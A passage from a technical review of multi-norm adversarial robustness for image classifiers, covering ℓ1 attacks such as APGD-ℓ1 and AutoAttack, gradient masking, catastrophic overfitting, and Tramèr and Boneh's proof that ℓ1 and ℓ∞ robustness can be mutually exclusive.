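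APGD-ℓ1 uses the exact projection. It begins by moving a fifth of all the values to explore quickly. At regular checkpoints, it counts the values changed in the best perturbation so far and sets the next steps to move two thirds of that number. When the number stops falling, the attack shortens its steps. For evaluation, it spends the first 60% of its steps in balls with three times and then twice the permitted radius, then projects back into the permitted ball. The most damaging perturbations probably lie on thin faces of the ℓ1 ball, which are hard to reach from inside it but easy to approach from a larger ball.

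AutoAttack is the fixed set of four attacks behind RobustBench's rankings. Croce and Hein built an ℓ1 version from these parts:

- APGD-ℓ1 on the usual training loss, with five runs of 100 steps.
- APGD-ℓ1 on a second loss that aims at particular wrong labels, also with five runs of 100 steps.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, keeps those that help and never uses a gradient.

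Some published ℓ1 accuracies fell sharply under this ensemble. The papers behind two ℓ∞-trained networks had reported ℓ1 accuracies of 81.18% and 59.63%, which would have meant excellent transfer from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. Under the ensemble at ε1 = 12, accuracy was 15.1% and 7.6%, though the first figure comes from a retrained copy because the original network was unavailable. Even at a radius of 8, accuracy was only 30.1% and 21.0%, so a modest mismatch in radius would not explain the difference.

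Multi-norm models lost less accuracy, but one of them proved weakest under a different norm than first reported. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with multi steepest descent (MSD) and reported accuracies of 48.0% under ℓ∞, 53.0% under ℓ1 and 47.0% under the union. The ensemble lowered the ℓ1 accuracy to 46.5%, below the ℓ∞ figure. Union accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under any single norm, so the published 47.0% was probably a little too high.

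### Gradient masking on MNIST

A better search doesn't help if the network's gradients contain no useful information, a problem called gradient masking. The ℓ∞-trained MNIST model is the best-studied case in work on several norms. Tramèr and Boneh trained one network against each norm, with ε∞ = 0.3, ε1 = 10 and ε2 = 2, and tested each with gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. In the table, "all" means that an image counts as robust only if it survived every attack in that norm.

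| Trained against | ℓ∞, all | ℓ1, SLIDE only | ℓ1, all | ℓ2, PGD only | ℓ2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 91.1 | 66.9 | 12.1 | 78.1 | 11.3 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 50.6 |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 70.4 | 68.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |

When tested with PGD alone, the ℓ∞-trained network appears more robust to ℓ2 attacks than the ℓ2-trained network, with 78.1% accuracy compared with 74.7%. Adding the other attacks reduces the ℓ∞-trained network's ℓ2 accuracy to 11.3%, close to the 8.5% of an undefended network. Its ℓ1 accuracy is also about the same as without adversarial training. The ℓ∞ training therefore neither helped nor noticeably harmed robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and the apparent transfer came from measuring with PGD alone.

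The cause is in the network's first layer. Nearly all of its filters have very small weights, but three each have one large weight and act as thresholds on individual pixels. These three filters output either α·max(0, x − 0.3) or α·max(0, x − 0.7), where x is the pixel's value and α is a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so it can't switch the threshold filters on or off.

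ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks are free to make larger changes to fewer pixels. The ℓ1 ball of radius 10 allows an attacker to push 33 black pixels just past 0.3, and the ℓ2 ball of radius 2 allows 44. But PGD has no way of knowing which pixels to push. At x = 0 the threshold filters output zero, and they still output zero if x rises slightly, so their gradient is zero. The loss resembles a step, with flat ground on either side, and PGD starts on the flat part with only the faint signal from the small-weight filters to guide it.

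Gradient-free attacks such as the Boundary Attack don't depend on that slope. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it gradually closer to the original, checking only the predicted label. On its own, it reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's ℓ2 accuracy to 14.0%. Under ℓ∞, PGD was much stronger, reducing accuracy to 91.1%, compared with 98.5% for the gradient-free attack. Good results from gradient-based attacks in the training norm therefore don't show that these attacks work in other norms.

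Maini and colleagues replicated the effect with their own ℓ∞-trained network. Its ℓ1 accuracy was 61.8% under PGD but 5.3% under the Pointwise Attack, a gradient-free method that starts from a heavily altered image and restores as many pixels as it can. They found single-weight filters in this network but not in their ℓ1-trained or ℓ2-trained ones. However, the number of such filters did not consistently predict masking across all their models, so the filters help explain masking in this network but are a less reliable sign of it in others.

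Training against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks can also produce gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh's networks trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone did not develop it, even though thresholding would have lowered their training loss, but their networks trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together learned to threshold. One of these had 77.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but 58.3% under all the ℓ2 attacks combined. Their accuracies of about 50% against the union of all three norms therefore reflect failed training as well as any real conflict between norms.

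### Two networks trained against ℓ1

A weak attack does more damage when it is used in adversarial training, because it can produce a broken baseline network. Maini et al. and Croce and Hein each trained a ResNet-18 against ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε1 = 12. The percentages below come from each group's own evaluation, which used nearly identical ℓ∞ radii (0.03 and 8/255).

| Test | 2020 network (Maini) | 2022 network (Croce) |
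|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 73.3 | 85.9 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 7.9 | 59.5 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 0.0 | 64.9 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 0.2 | 22.1 |
| Union | 0.0 | 22.1 |

Maini and colleagues measured the first network's accuracy at 69.1% under their own ℓ1 PGD, the attack it had trained on, but only 8.4% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. The second network's accuracy under the same PGD attack was 59.5%, so without the Pointwise Attack, the first network would have looked more robust.

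Its results wrongly suggest that ℓ1 training gives no robustness to ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, but Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network has a good deal of ℓ2 robustness and some ℓ∞ robustness. The results also make adding two more norms to training appear to greatly improve ℓ1 robustness, because the MSD model's reported ℓ1 accuracy is 53.0% and the baseline's is 7.9%. When Croce and Hein trained both kinds of model under the same conditions, the MSD model's ℓ1 accuracy was 49.5%, 10.0 points lower than the ℓ1-trained network's.

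Masking is unlikely to have inflated the 59.5% figure, although that figure comes from only the two versions of APGD. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein had trained a similar ResNet-18 with APGD-ℓ1 and tested it against a much wider range of attacks. Its accuracy was 60.3% under their full ensemble and 59.7% under five other attacks, including the Pointwise Attack, taking the worst result for each image.

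They also reproduced the failure with SLIDE. Early in training, a network trained on ten-step SLIDE attacks resisted both SLIDE and a 100-step APGD-ℓ1. Around the 4,000th training update, its accuracy under APGD-ℓ1 fell to nearly zero while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. A network trained on ten-step APGD-ℓ1 never had this drop in accuracy.

This is catastrophic overfitting, which *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines as overfitting to a weak training attack and not to the training data. Ordinary overfitting shows up as a gap between training and test accuracy. In the paper's ℓ∞ example, the model was trained against an attack that takes a single gradient-sign step. Around the 13th pass through the data, accuracy under that attack suddenly rose on both the training and test images, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell. Testing on held-out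 images therefore detects catastrophic overfitting only if the experimenter also uses a different attack.

Under ℓ∞ the known cases involve one-step attacks, whereas under ℓ1 even a ten-step attack can cause the collapse. Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations all have about the same sparsity, so that the network never sees the rest of the ball, but they say they have no final explanation. Other evidence fits their guess:

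- Making SLIDE move 5% of the values instead of 1% prevented the collapse, though the network reached only about 50% ℓ1 accuracy.
- Tramèr and Boneh also found that training with a fixed sparsity failed. They instead drew the share of values at random between 0.5% and 20% for each attack and doubled the steps to 20, and their ℓ1-trained network held up at its smaller radius.
- Maini and colleagues randomised the sparsity too, but only between 5 and 20 values, or 0.2% to 0.7% of the image. Their network failed.

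The radii and training schedules also differed, so these comparisons don't isolate sparsity as the cause. They do suggest that early reports of ℓ1 robustness being unattainable on its own resulted from the training attack rather than from ℓ1 itself.

### How close current attacks come to the worst case

APGD-ℓ1 also misses some adversarial perturbations. Shirian and colleagues limited how much an ℓ1 attack could change any single value. Such a limit only removes perturbations from the allowed set, so it could never raise a perfect attack's success rate. But on an ordinarily trained vision transformer for ImageNet, a limit of 4/255 raised APGD-ℓ1's success rate from 63.50% to 67.25%, so the unrestricted attack had missed perturbations that were available to it. On the same network, SLIDE succeeded on 71.12% of images and FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation,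 on 76.00%, which made APGD-ℓ1 the weakest of the three despite its having the best record on CIFAR-10.

They also found that enforcing the limit at every step gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping a finished perturbation. As with the pixel range, an attack has to account for the limit during its search. Because a limit weakened the attacks by different amounts on different adversarially trained networks, testing only with spread-out ℓ1 perturbations would be a poor way to compare an ℓ1-trained network with an ℓ∞-trained one.

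Scionis and colleagues combine many minimum-norm attacks like FMN and, for each image, keep the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found. They then pick a smaller ensemble that comes as close as possible to the full pool's result within a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes through the network). The selection starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds whichever extra queries bring the largest improvement per query.

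These ensembles were tested on 13 networks not used to choose them. Under ℓ1, they matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 networks with 4,000 queries per image and on all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ2, they did so on 12 networks with 4,000 queries, and under ℓ∞ on at most 10. AutoAttack is therefore hard to beat under ℓ∞ but leaves room for improvement under ℓ1, the norm on which most claims about trade-offs depend. The full pool contains only known attacks, so even its results are upper bounds on true robustness.

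Minimum distances would also be useful for work on several norms. With one distance per image and norm, anyone could compute union accuracy for any radii by counting the images whose distance exceeds the radius in every norm. Being able to compare models at different radii would help because their rankings change with the radius.

### Measuring union accuracy credibly

To measure union accuracy, an image has to be counted as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in every norm. One of Tramèr and Boneh's multi-norm MNIST networks had accuracies of 66.3%, 62.4% and 68.6% under three ℓ1 attacks, but it classified only 53.9% of images correctly under all three.

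Attacks that begin from a random point also need restarts, because an unlucky start can make a vulnerable image look robust. Maini and colleagues found that up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points across all their models. They left out restarts when comparing MSD with Tramèr and Boneh's published results because they believed Tramèr and Boneh had used none. But Tramèr and Boneh's paper lists 40 restarts on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10 for its PGD and SLIDE attacks, so the comparison probably favors MSD.

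At least one strong attack should work without gradients. On eleven of the twelve networks in *Mind the Box*, the two versions of APGD-ℓ1 came within 0.3 points of Croce and Hein's full ensemble. The twelfth was already known for masked gradients, and there they left accuracy at 27.2%, compared with 20.2% for Square Attack alone and 16.9% for the ensemble. ALMA, another gradient-based attack, only lowered that network's accuracy from 79.4% on unaltered images to 75.0%. But a gradient-free attack can't replace the others. On the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50, the Pointwise Attack left accuracy at 57.6% and Square Attack at 28.0%, while the full ensemble reduced it to 4.9%.

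Including attacks that the network did not train on also helps. Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network did slightly better under their ensemble than under the five outside attacks, which they attribute to mild overfitting to APGD-ℓ1.

Finally, a union accuracy means little without the radius for every norm, and published radii can be wrong. One multi-norm paper reported 55.0% accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8, but its authors told Croce and Hein that they had used a radius of 12. Under the attack ensemble, accuracy was 51.9% at radius 12, slightly below the reported figure, and 60.6% at radius 8, so a reader who trusted the printed radius would have underestimated the model's robustness.

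## Why robustness to one norm can exclude robustness to another

Existing proofs that robustness to one norm can exclude robustness to another concern data much simpler than photographs. The simplest proofs are about linear classifiers, which multiply each input value by a weight, add up the products and predict one of two labels, +1 or −1, according to the sign of the total.

### Linear classifiers and the dual norm

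The total, or score, is w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights, x is the image and b is a constant. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the image. The most harmful δ is the steepest PGD step, with the weights in place of the gradient and ε as the step size. Under ℓ∞, it changes every value, so the score shifts by ε‖w‖1. Under ℓ1, it changes only the value with the largest weight, so the score shifts by ε‖w‖∞. Under ℓ2, the shift is ε‖w‖2.

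An ℓp perturbation of size at most ε can shift the score by at most ε‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is the dual norm of ℓp, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other and ℓ2 is its own dual. A correctly classified image stays correctly classified under every such perturbation if its score is more than ε‖w‖q from zero.

Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change any predictions, so weight vectors need to be compared at a common scale. With 10,000 inputs, a concentrated vector with a single nonzero weight of 1 and a spread vector with 10,000 weights of 0.01 both have ℓ2 norm 1. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε shifts the concentrated classifier's score by ε and the spread classifier's by 100ε. An ℓ1 attack of size ε shifts them by ε and 0.01ε, respectively. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks therefore favours a few large weights, while robustness to ℓ1 attacks favours many small ones.

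This creates a conflict only for some data. If one input value were always 100 for one class and −100 for the other, the concentrated classifier would easily withstand small perturbations in both norms.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved the connection between perturbations and weight norms for support vector machines (SVMs) in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), before most work on adversarial examples. SVMs are linear classifiers trained on the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). In the paper, the adversary divides one budget c among all the training examples. If no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, minimising the worst-case loss is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss plus c times the dual norm of w. In adversarial training, each example gets the full radius ε, so the term ε‖w‖q appears inside each example's loss, but the norm is the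 same.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) applied this to defence in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. A defender who expects ℓ1 attacks should penalise ‖w‖∞, which evens out the weights, and one who expects ℓ∞ attacks should penalise ‖w‖1, which sets many weights to zero. They tested the ℓ1 advice on a spam filter that used 200 words and a malicious-PDF detector that used 114 keyword counts. As the attacker changed more words or keywords, the SVM with the ‖w‖∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly.

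They ran no ℓ∞ attacks, but *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) supports the other half of the advice. When training examples were scarce relative to the number of inputs, penalizing ‖w‖1 gave lower error under ℓ∞ attacks than the other penalties did, both in the paper's formulas and in simulations with 1,000 inputs.

Even training without attacks favours robustness in some norm. When there are more input features than training examples and the classes are separable, infinitely many linear classifiers fit the data. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) explains that steepest-descent methods converge to the one with the smallest weights in a particular norm, which makes it the most robust classifier in the dual norm. Gradient descent is steepest descent in the ℓ2 norm, so it converges to the classifier most robust to ℓ2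 perturbations.

For a neural network, the dual-norm formula is only an approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) replaces w with the gradient, which is accurate only where the loss is nearly linear. Non-linearity might therefore allow a network to avoid the conflict.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh ruled out that escape for one artificial task. They took the task from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, who had used it to show a conflict between ordinary accuracy and ℓ∞ robustness. Each example has a label y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and d + 1 input values:

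- The strong feature x0 equals y with probability p0 and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x1 to xd are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1. Here η = α/√d for some constant α.

Suppose d = 10,000 and α = 2, so η = 0.02, and suppose p0 is 97.7%. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all the weak features has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label unless the sum is more than two standard deviations from its mean in the direction of the wrong label. The sign of the sum therefore matches the label 97.7% of the time, which is equal to p0.

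A classifier can therefore be quite accurate using only x0 or only the sum. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.04 can't change the sign of x0, but it can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the mean of the sum from 200 to −200 for examples labelled +1. An ℓ1 attack of radius 2 can change x0 from +1 to −1 but can shift the sum by at most 2.

The table gives the resulting robust accuracies in percent. It includes a classifier that combines both sources in the best proportion for unaltered data. This classifier outputs the sign of 3.76·sign(x0) + 0.04·(x1 + … + xd).

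| Classifier | Unaltered data | ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.04 | ℓ1 attack, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x0 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |
| Best combination for unaltered data | 99.5 | 14.1 | 85.3 |

In every row, the two accuracies under attack add up to slightly less than 100%.

### The proof that no classifier resists both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, on this task, the average of any classifier's error under ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 2η and its error under ℓ1 perturbations of radius 2 is at least 1/2.

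The proof uses two kinds of altered example. In kind A, x0 is distributed as if the label were +1, and the weak features as if it were −1. Kind B is the reverse.

1. Let the ℓ∞ attacker subtract 2yη from every weak feature and leave x0 alone. The means of the weak features change from yη to −yη. Examples labelled +1 become kind A, and examples labelled −1 become kind B.
2. Let the ℓ1 attacker replace x0 with −x0 and leave the weak features alone. Since x0 is either +1 or −1, this takes a perturbation of exactly 2. Examples labelled +1 become kind B, and examples labelled −1 become kind A.
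3. Take any classifier. Let a be the probability that it outputs +1 on an example of kind A, and b the probability that it outputs +1 on an example of kind B.
4. Its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack is ½a + ½(1 − b), because the two labels are equally common. Its accuracy under the ℓ1 attack is ½b + ½(1 − a).
5. These add up to exactly 1. The attackers used one particular perturbation each, and the worst perturbation in each ball can only do more damage. The two robust accuracies therefore add up to at most 1, and their average is at most 50%.

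After either attack, the strong feature x0 indicates one label and the weak features indicate the other. A classifier that relies on x0 in such cases is right after every ℓ∞ attack on an input whose x0 was correct, but wrong after the matching ℓ1 attacks. Knowing that an attack has taken place doesn't help, because the two attacks produce the same inputs with opposite labels. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's form, its training or the amount of data, so a larger network or a better training method would make no difference.

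The two perturbation sets are therefore mutually exclusive, since a classifier that always answers +1 already has an error of 50% under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's formal definition of mutual exclusivity requires an average error of at least 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of classes, but this equals the error of guessing only when there are two classes. With ten classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, yet two perturbation sets would count as mutually exclusive at an average error of 10%. This mistake doesn't affect the theorem, which has two classes.

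### Other pairs of norms

Reversing x0 takes a perturbation of size 2 in every norm, because it changes a single value. Reversing the weak features takes a change of 2η in each of d values, and the ℓr norm of that change is 2α·d^(1/r − 1/2). For d = 10,000 and α = 2 the costs are:

| Norm | Cost of reversing x0 | Cost of reversing all weak features |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 400 |
| ℓ4/3 | 2 | 40 |
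| ℓ2 | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.04 |

As the dimension grows, the perturbation needed to reverse the weak features gets larger in norms below ℓ2 and shrinks towards zero in norms above ℓ2. Tramèr and Boneh use this to extend the theorem to any dual pair ℓp and ℓq with p below 2. For example, robustness to ℓ4/3 perturbations of radius 2 and robustness to ℓ4 perturbations of radius 0.4 are mutually exclusive on this task. Either attack is easy to resist alone, since a classifier that uses the sum of the weak features keeps 96.4% accuracy under the ℓ4/3 attack, and one that uses x0 keeps 97.7% under the ℓ4 attack.

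The proof works whenever one ball contains a perturbation that reverses x0 and the other contains a perturbation that reverses the weak features. The same conflict therefore arises between any ℓp norm with p < 2 and any with p > 2, even if the two norms are not dual.

Pairs that include ℓ2 need stronger weak features. At α = 2, an ℓ2 perturbation of radius 2 shifts the sum by 200, which cancels its mean, so the sum is not robust even to the ℓ2 attack alone. At α = 4, the sum is 97.7% accurate under this attack, and ℓ2 perturbations of radius 2 are then mutually exclusive with ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 0.08. Unlike the margin for ℓ1, this margin does not grow with the dimension.

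The same task also produces a conflict between ℓ∞ perturbations and perturbations outside the ℓp norms. If the features form a grid, a small rotation or translation of the image can hide x0 among the weak features. For translations of up to three pixels, Tramèr and Boneh estimate that any classifier's error, averaged over translations and ℓ∞ perturbations, is at least about 42.5%, although a separate classifier for each type has an error below 10%.

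### Robust features depend on the perturbation set

Tsipras and colleagues considered only ℓ∞ attacks when they called x0 the "robust" feature and the others "non-robust". Under ℓ1 attacks, the labels would be swapped.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines robust features only relative to a chosen set Δ of perturbations. A feature is any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x), which is positive if the feature tends to agree with the label y. Its robust usefulness is the average of the lowest value that y·f(x + δ) can take for δ in Δ. A feature is robust if this second average is also positive.

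Applied to the artificial task, the definition gives these values:

| Feature | Usefulness | Under ℓ∞, radius 0.04 | Under ℓ1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 0.95 | 0.91 | −1.05 |
| A single weak feature | 0.02 | −0.02 | −1.98 |
| Sum of weak features, rescaled | 0.89 | −0.89 | 0.89 |

No single weak feature is robust to ℓ1 perturbations, because an attacker can use the entire radius on it. Their sum is robust because the attacker can't change many of its 10,000 terms by much. Robustness therefore depends on both the perturbation set and the function of the input, and pooling many fragile measurements can produce a robust one.

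Ilyas and colleagues also tested their idea on CIFAR-10. They rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. A new network trained on these images without adversarial training had good accuracy on both unaltered and attacked test images. If CIFAR-10 resembles the artificial task, rebuilding the images from an ℓ1-trained network would preserve different features than rebuilding them from an ℓ∞-trained one.

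*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives an exact formula for the best linear classifier under ℓ∞ attacks when the classes are normally distributed. If the features are independent and equally noisy, each feature's weight is its mean moved towards zero by ε, and any feature whose mean is within ε of zero gets no weight. With ε = 0.04, this removes all 10,000 weak features, which have means of only 0.02.

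Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the ℓ∞-robust one gave them none. This is evidence that real images contain weak features of the kind that ℓ∞ attacks destroy. The theorem also assumes strong features that a small ℓ1 attack can destroy, and this result doesn't show that real images contain those.

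### How much depends on the premises

The theorem assumes that all the strong evidence is in a single input value. If there were five independent strong features instead, each matching the label 97.7% of the time, the conflict would disappear. Changing the sign of one feature takes an ℓ1 perturbation of more than 1, so an attacker with radius 2 could change only one of them. A majority vote of the five signs would be correct on 99.5% of examples under that attack and under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.04.

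The trade-off also depends on the radii. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 2η fully reverses the weak features, but one of radius 1.5η leaves some useful information in the combined evidence. Tramèr and Boneh show that a classifier can do better than guessing at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5η, even when the ℓ1 radius is 3. Their classifier outputs the sign of 3·sign(x0) + (2/√d)·(x1 + … + xd).

Using only the sign of x0 limits the damage from the ℓ1 attack, since moving x0 further has no extra effect. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, the union accuracy is about 67%. No linear classifier can exceed 50% here, so non-linearity does help once the radii are smaller. (An attacker who may blend the two kinds of perturbation still reduces every classifier to guessing at these radii.)

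Lowering the ℓ1 radius from 2 to 1.95 has an even larger effect. An ℓ1 attacker can then move x0 from +1 only as far as −0.95, while an ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.04 must leave it at 0.96 or above. A classifier can therefore rely on x0 when its absolute value is at least 0.96 and otherwise use the sum of weak features. This rule has a union accuracy of about 95.4%, compared with a maximum of 50% at radius 2.

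That escape works only because x0 is always exactly +1 or −1, so a classifier can detect tampering. For their result on rotations, Tramèr and Boneh use a version in which x0 is normally distributed with mean y and standard deviation 1/α, or 0.5 here. An ℓ1 attack of radius 1.95 then falls 0.05 short of fully reversing the mean of x0. This is a tenth of a standard deviation, which a classifier can hardly detect. The same proof, adjusted for this mismatch, gives an average accuracy of at most 52%. The conflict between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ therefore doesn't depend on an exact radius once the strong feature has some natural variation.

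### Two concentric spheres

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes an earlier argument about ℓ2 and ℓ∞, using two classes that lie on concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. It defines the decision axis for each norm as the set of points equally far from both classes, and treats this axis as the most robust boundary in that norm.

When the two classes are concentric spheres, the decision axis under ℓ2 is the sphere halfway between them. The axis under ℓ∞ is a different surface, which can be located by growing a cube outwards from the pole of the inner sphere until its corners touch the outer sphere. In d dimensions, a cube's corners are √d times as far from its centre as its faces are, so in high dimensions the cube is still small when they touch. With radii of 1 and 2 in 10,001 dimensions, the ℓ∞ axis passes within 0.017 of the inner sphere's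 pole. An ℓ2 perturbation of that size can cross the ℓ∞ axis, whereas reaching the ℓ2 axis takes a perturbation of 0.5.

In this example, the halfway sphere is optimal in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ if robustness is measured as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measure it, by the smallest perturbation that takes any point of either class to the boundary. The two spheres are only 0.01 apart in ℓ∞ along the diagonals, so no boundary between them can guarantee ℓ∞ robustness beyond a radius of 0.005, and the halfway sphere guarantees exactly that radius. The example therefore doesn't support their conclusions that improving ℓ∞ robustness here requires a loss of ℓ2 robustness and that, in general, no boundary can be optimal in all norms.

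There could still be a trade-off in the share of points that withstand larger perturbations. At the inner sphere's pole, for instance, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.017 to the ℓ∞ axis and 0.011 to the halfway sphere.

They also trained networks with a loss designed for ℓ∞ robustness, and these networks became less robust to ℓ2 attacks as the dimension grew. This is good evidence that a method aimed at ℓ∞ robustness can produce a boundary that is fragile under ℓ2. In the terms used for the CIFAR-10 experiments, this is a failure of robustness to transfer, because another available boundary would have been robust under both norms.

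### Lower bounds for any perturbation set

Later, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gave a general way to check for conflicts. For two equally common classes and almost any set of permitted perturbations, the method pairs examples from opposite classes that can be perturbed into the same input. A classifier can get at most one example in each pair right, so a pairing that covers 60% of the examples implies an error of at least 30%. The paper proves that the pairing that covers the most examples gives the exact lowest achievable error.

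The perturbation set can be the union of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball. In Tramèr and Boneh's task, one can pair each example (x0, x1, …, xd) labelled +1 with the example (−x0, x1 − 2η, …, xd − 2η) labelled −1. An ℓ∞ attack on the first and an ℓ1 attack on the second both produce (x0, x1 − 2η, …, xd − 2η). This pairing covers every example, so the lowest possible union error is 50%. The theorem about average error is stronger, because average error cannot exceed union error.

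Bhagoji and colleagues also solve the case where the two classes are normally distributed with the same spread, for any convex, symmetric perturbation set. The best classifier is linear, and its error depends on how close together the attacker can move the two class means.

When x0 is normally distributed, their formula gives a best possible accuracy of 97.3% against the ℓ∞ attack alone and 97.7% against the ℓ1 attack alone. A classifier designed for one attack therefore loses little accuracy to it, even though no classifier averages more than 50% across the two. Their result for normal distributions doesn't apply to the union of the two balls, which isn't convex, so non-linear classifiers such as Tramèr and Boneh's could do better than linear ones at smaller radii.

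*Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) uses a related argument for attackers who can change only a limited number of values. Such an attacker can replace selected values with noise unrelated to the label. No classifier can then be more accurate than the best classifier that uses only the remaining values. As in the ℓ1 case, the damage depends on how much of the evidence lies in the few values the attacker can change.

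### What follows for natural images

ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations of photographs are probably not mutually exclusive. Researchers choose the radii so that a person can still recognise the object after any permitted change of either type. If they succeed, the person's own labelling is a classifier that resists both types, so robustness to one can't exclude robustness to the other. In the artificial task, by contrast, the attacks destroy the information about the label, so even a perfectly informed observer could only guess.

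The usual CIFAR-10 radii also fit the theorem's ℓ1 premise poorly. An ℓ1 attack can turn four pixels from black to white, and few objects are recognisable only from those four pixels. The ℓ∞ premise is more plausible, since an image may well contain thousands of weak cues that a change of 8/255 can reverse.

Calculations on real datasets also suggest that overlap between the classes isn't the main obstacle. Bhagoji and colleagues applied their pairing method to MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks taken separately. The best robust networks of 2019 had errors far above the minimum that the overlap required, and the gap widened as the radius grew, especially on CIFAR-10. They didn't do this for unions of norms, and a bound computed from a finite set of images is weak evidence about unseen ones.

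Later papers have used mutual exclusion more loosely, to explain conflicts between attacks in general. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses it qualitatively in this way and measures the conflicts for 21 attacks, starting from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network. Training against ℓp attacks mostly increased robustness to semantic attacks, a group that includes many natural image corruptions, but training against most semantic attacks reduced ℓp robustness. True mutual exclusion would work in both directions, so this asymmetry needs another explanation, such as the training method or the starting network.

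Tramèr and Boneh are cautious about applying the theorem to photographs. They note that their distribution is much simpler than real data and doesn't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics of images that share some properties with the artificial task. If so, a network may face the conflict between x0 and the weak features because of what it has learned, even when the images contain enough evidence to avoid it. Better training could then recover some of the robustness that networks lose when they have to resist perturbations in several norms, but how much would have to be measured on real images.

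## What robustness to two norms implies for attacks between them

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one norm for each image and stays inside that norm's ball. But many small perturbations lie outside both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, and a real attacker can use those too. Whether a model that is robust to perturbations in both balls is also robust to these in-between perturbations depends on how close to linear the model is.

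### Mixtures of two perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh studied what they call affine attacks, in which the attacker splits a budget between two types of perturbation. The attacker chooses a share β between 0 and 1, then adds a perturbation from the ℓ1 ball scaled by β to one from the ℓ∞ ball scaled by 1 − β. With β = 1/3 and the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the attacker can turn one black pixel white and shift all the remaining values by about 5/255.

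Such mixtures can lie outside both balls. For example, changing one value by 0.1 and a thousand others by 0.015 exceeds both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits. When this perturbation is treated as a mixture, the one large change uses less than 1% of the ℓ1 radius, and the thousand small changes use 48% of the ℓ∞ radius.

The convex hull of the union is the set of all weighted averages of perturbations in the union. For two ℓp balls, the hull is the same as the set of mixtures. The terms in any weighted average can be split into those from the ℓ1 ball and those from the ℓ∞ ball. Because each ball is convex, each group's average lies in its own ball, and combining the two averages gives a mixture.

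### Why mixtures add nothing against a linear classifier

Suppose a linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b and assigns a score of s > 0 to an image with label +1.

1. Suppose that no perturbation in either ball changes the prediction. Then w·r1 > −s for every r1 in the ℓ1 ball, and w·r∞ > −s for every r∞ in the ℓ∞ ball.
2. A mixture has the form β·r1 + (1 − β)·r∞, so it changes the score by β(w·r1) + (1 − β)(w·r∞).
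3. This is a weighted average of two numbers above −s, so it's above −s too, and the prediction stays the same.

The argument for label −1 is the same with the signs reversed. A linear classifier therefore has the same robust accuracy under the union, mixtures and the convex hull on any data. Tramèr and Boneh note that the proof also covers any model that is linear within the two balls around each image.

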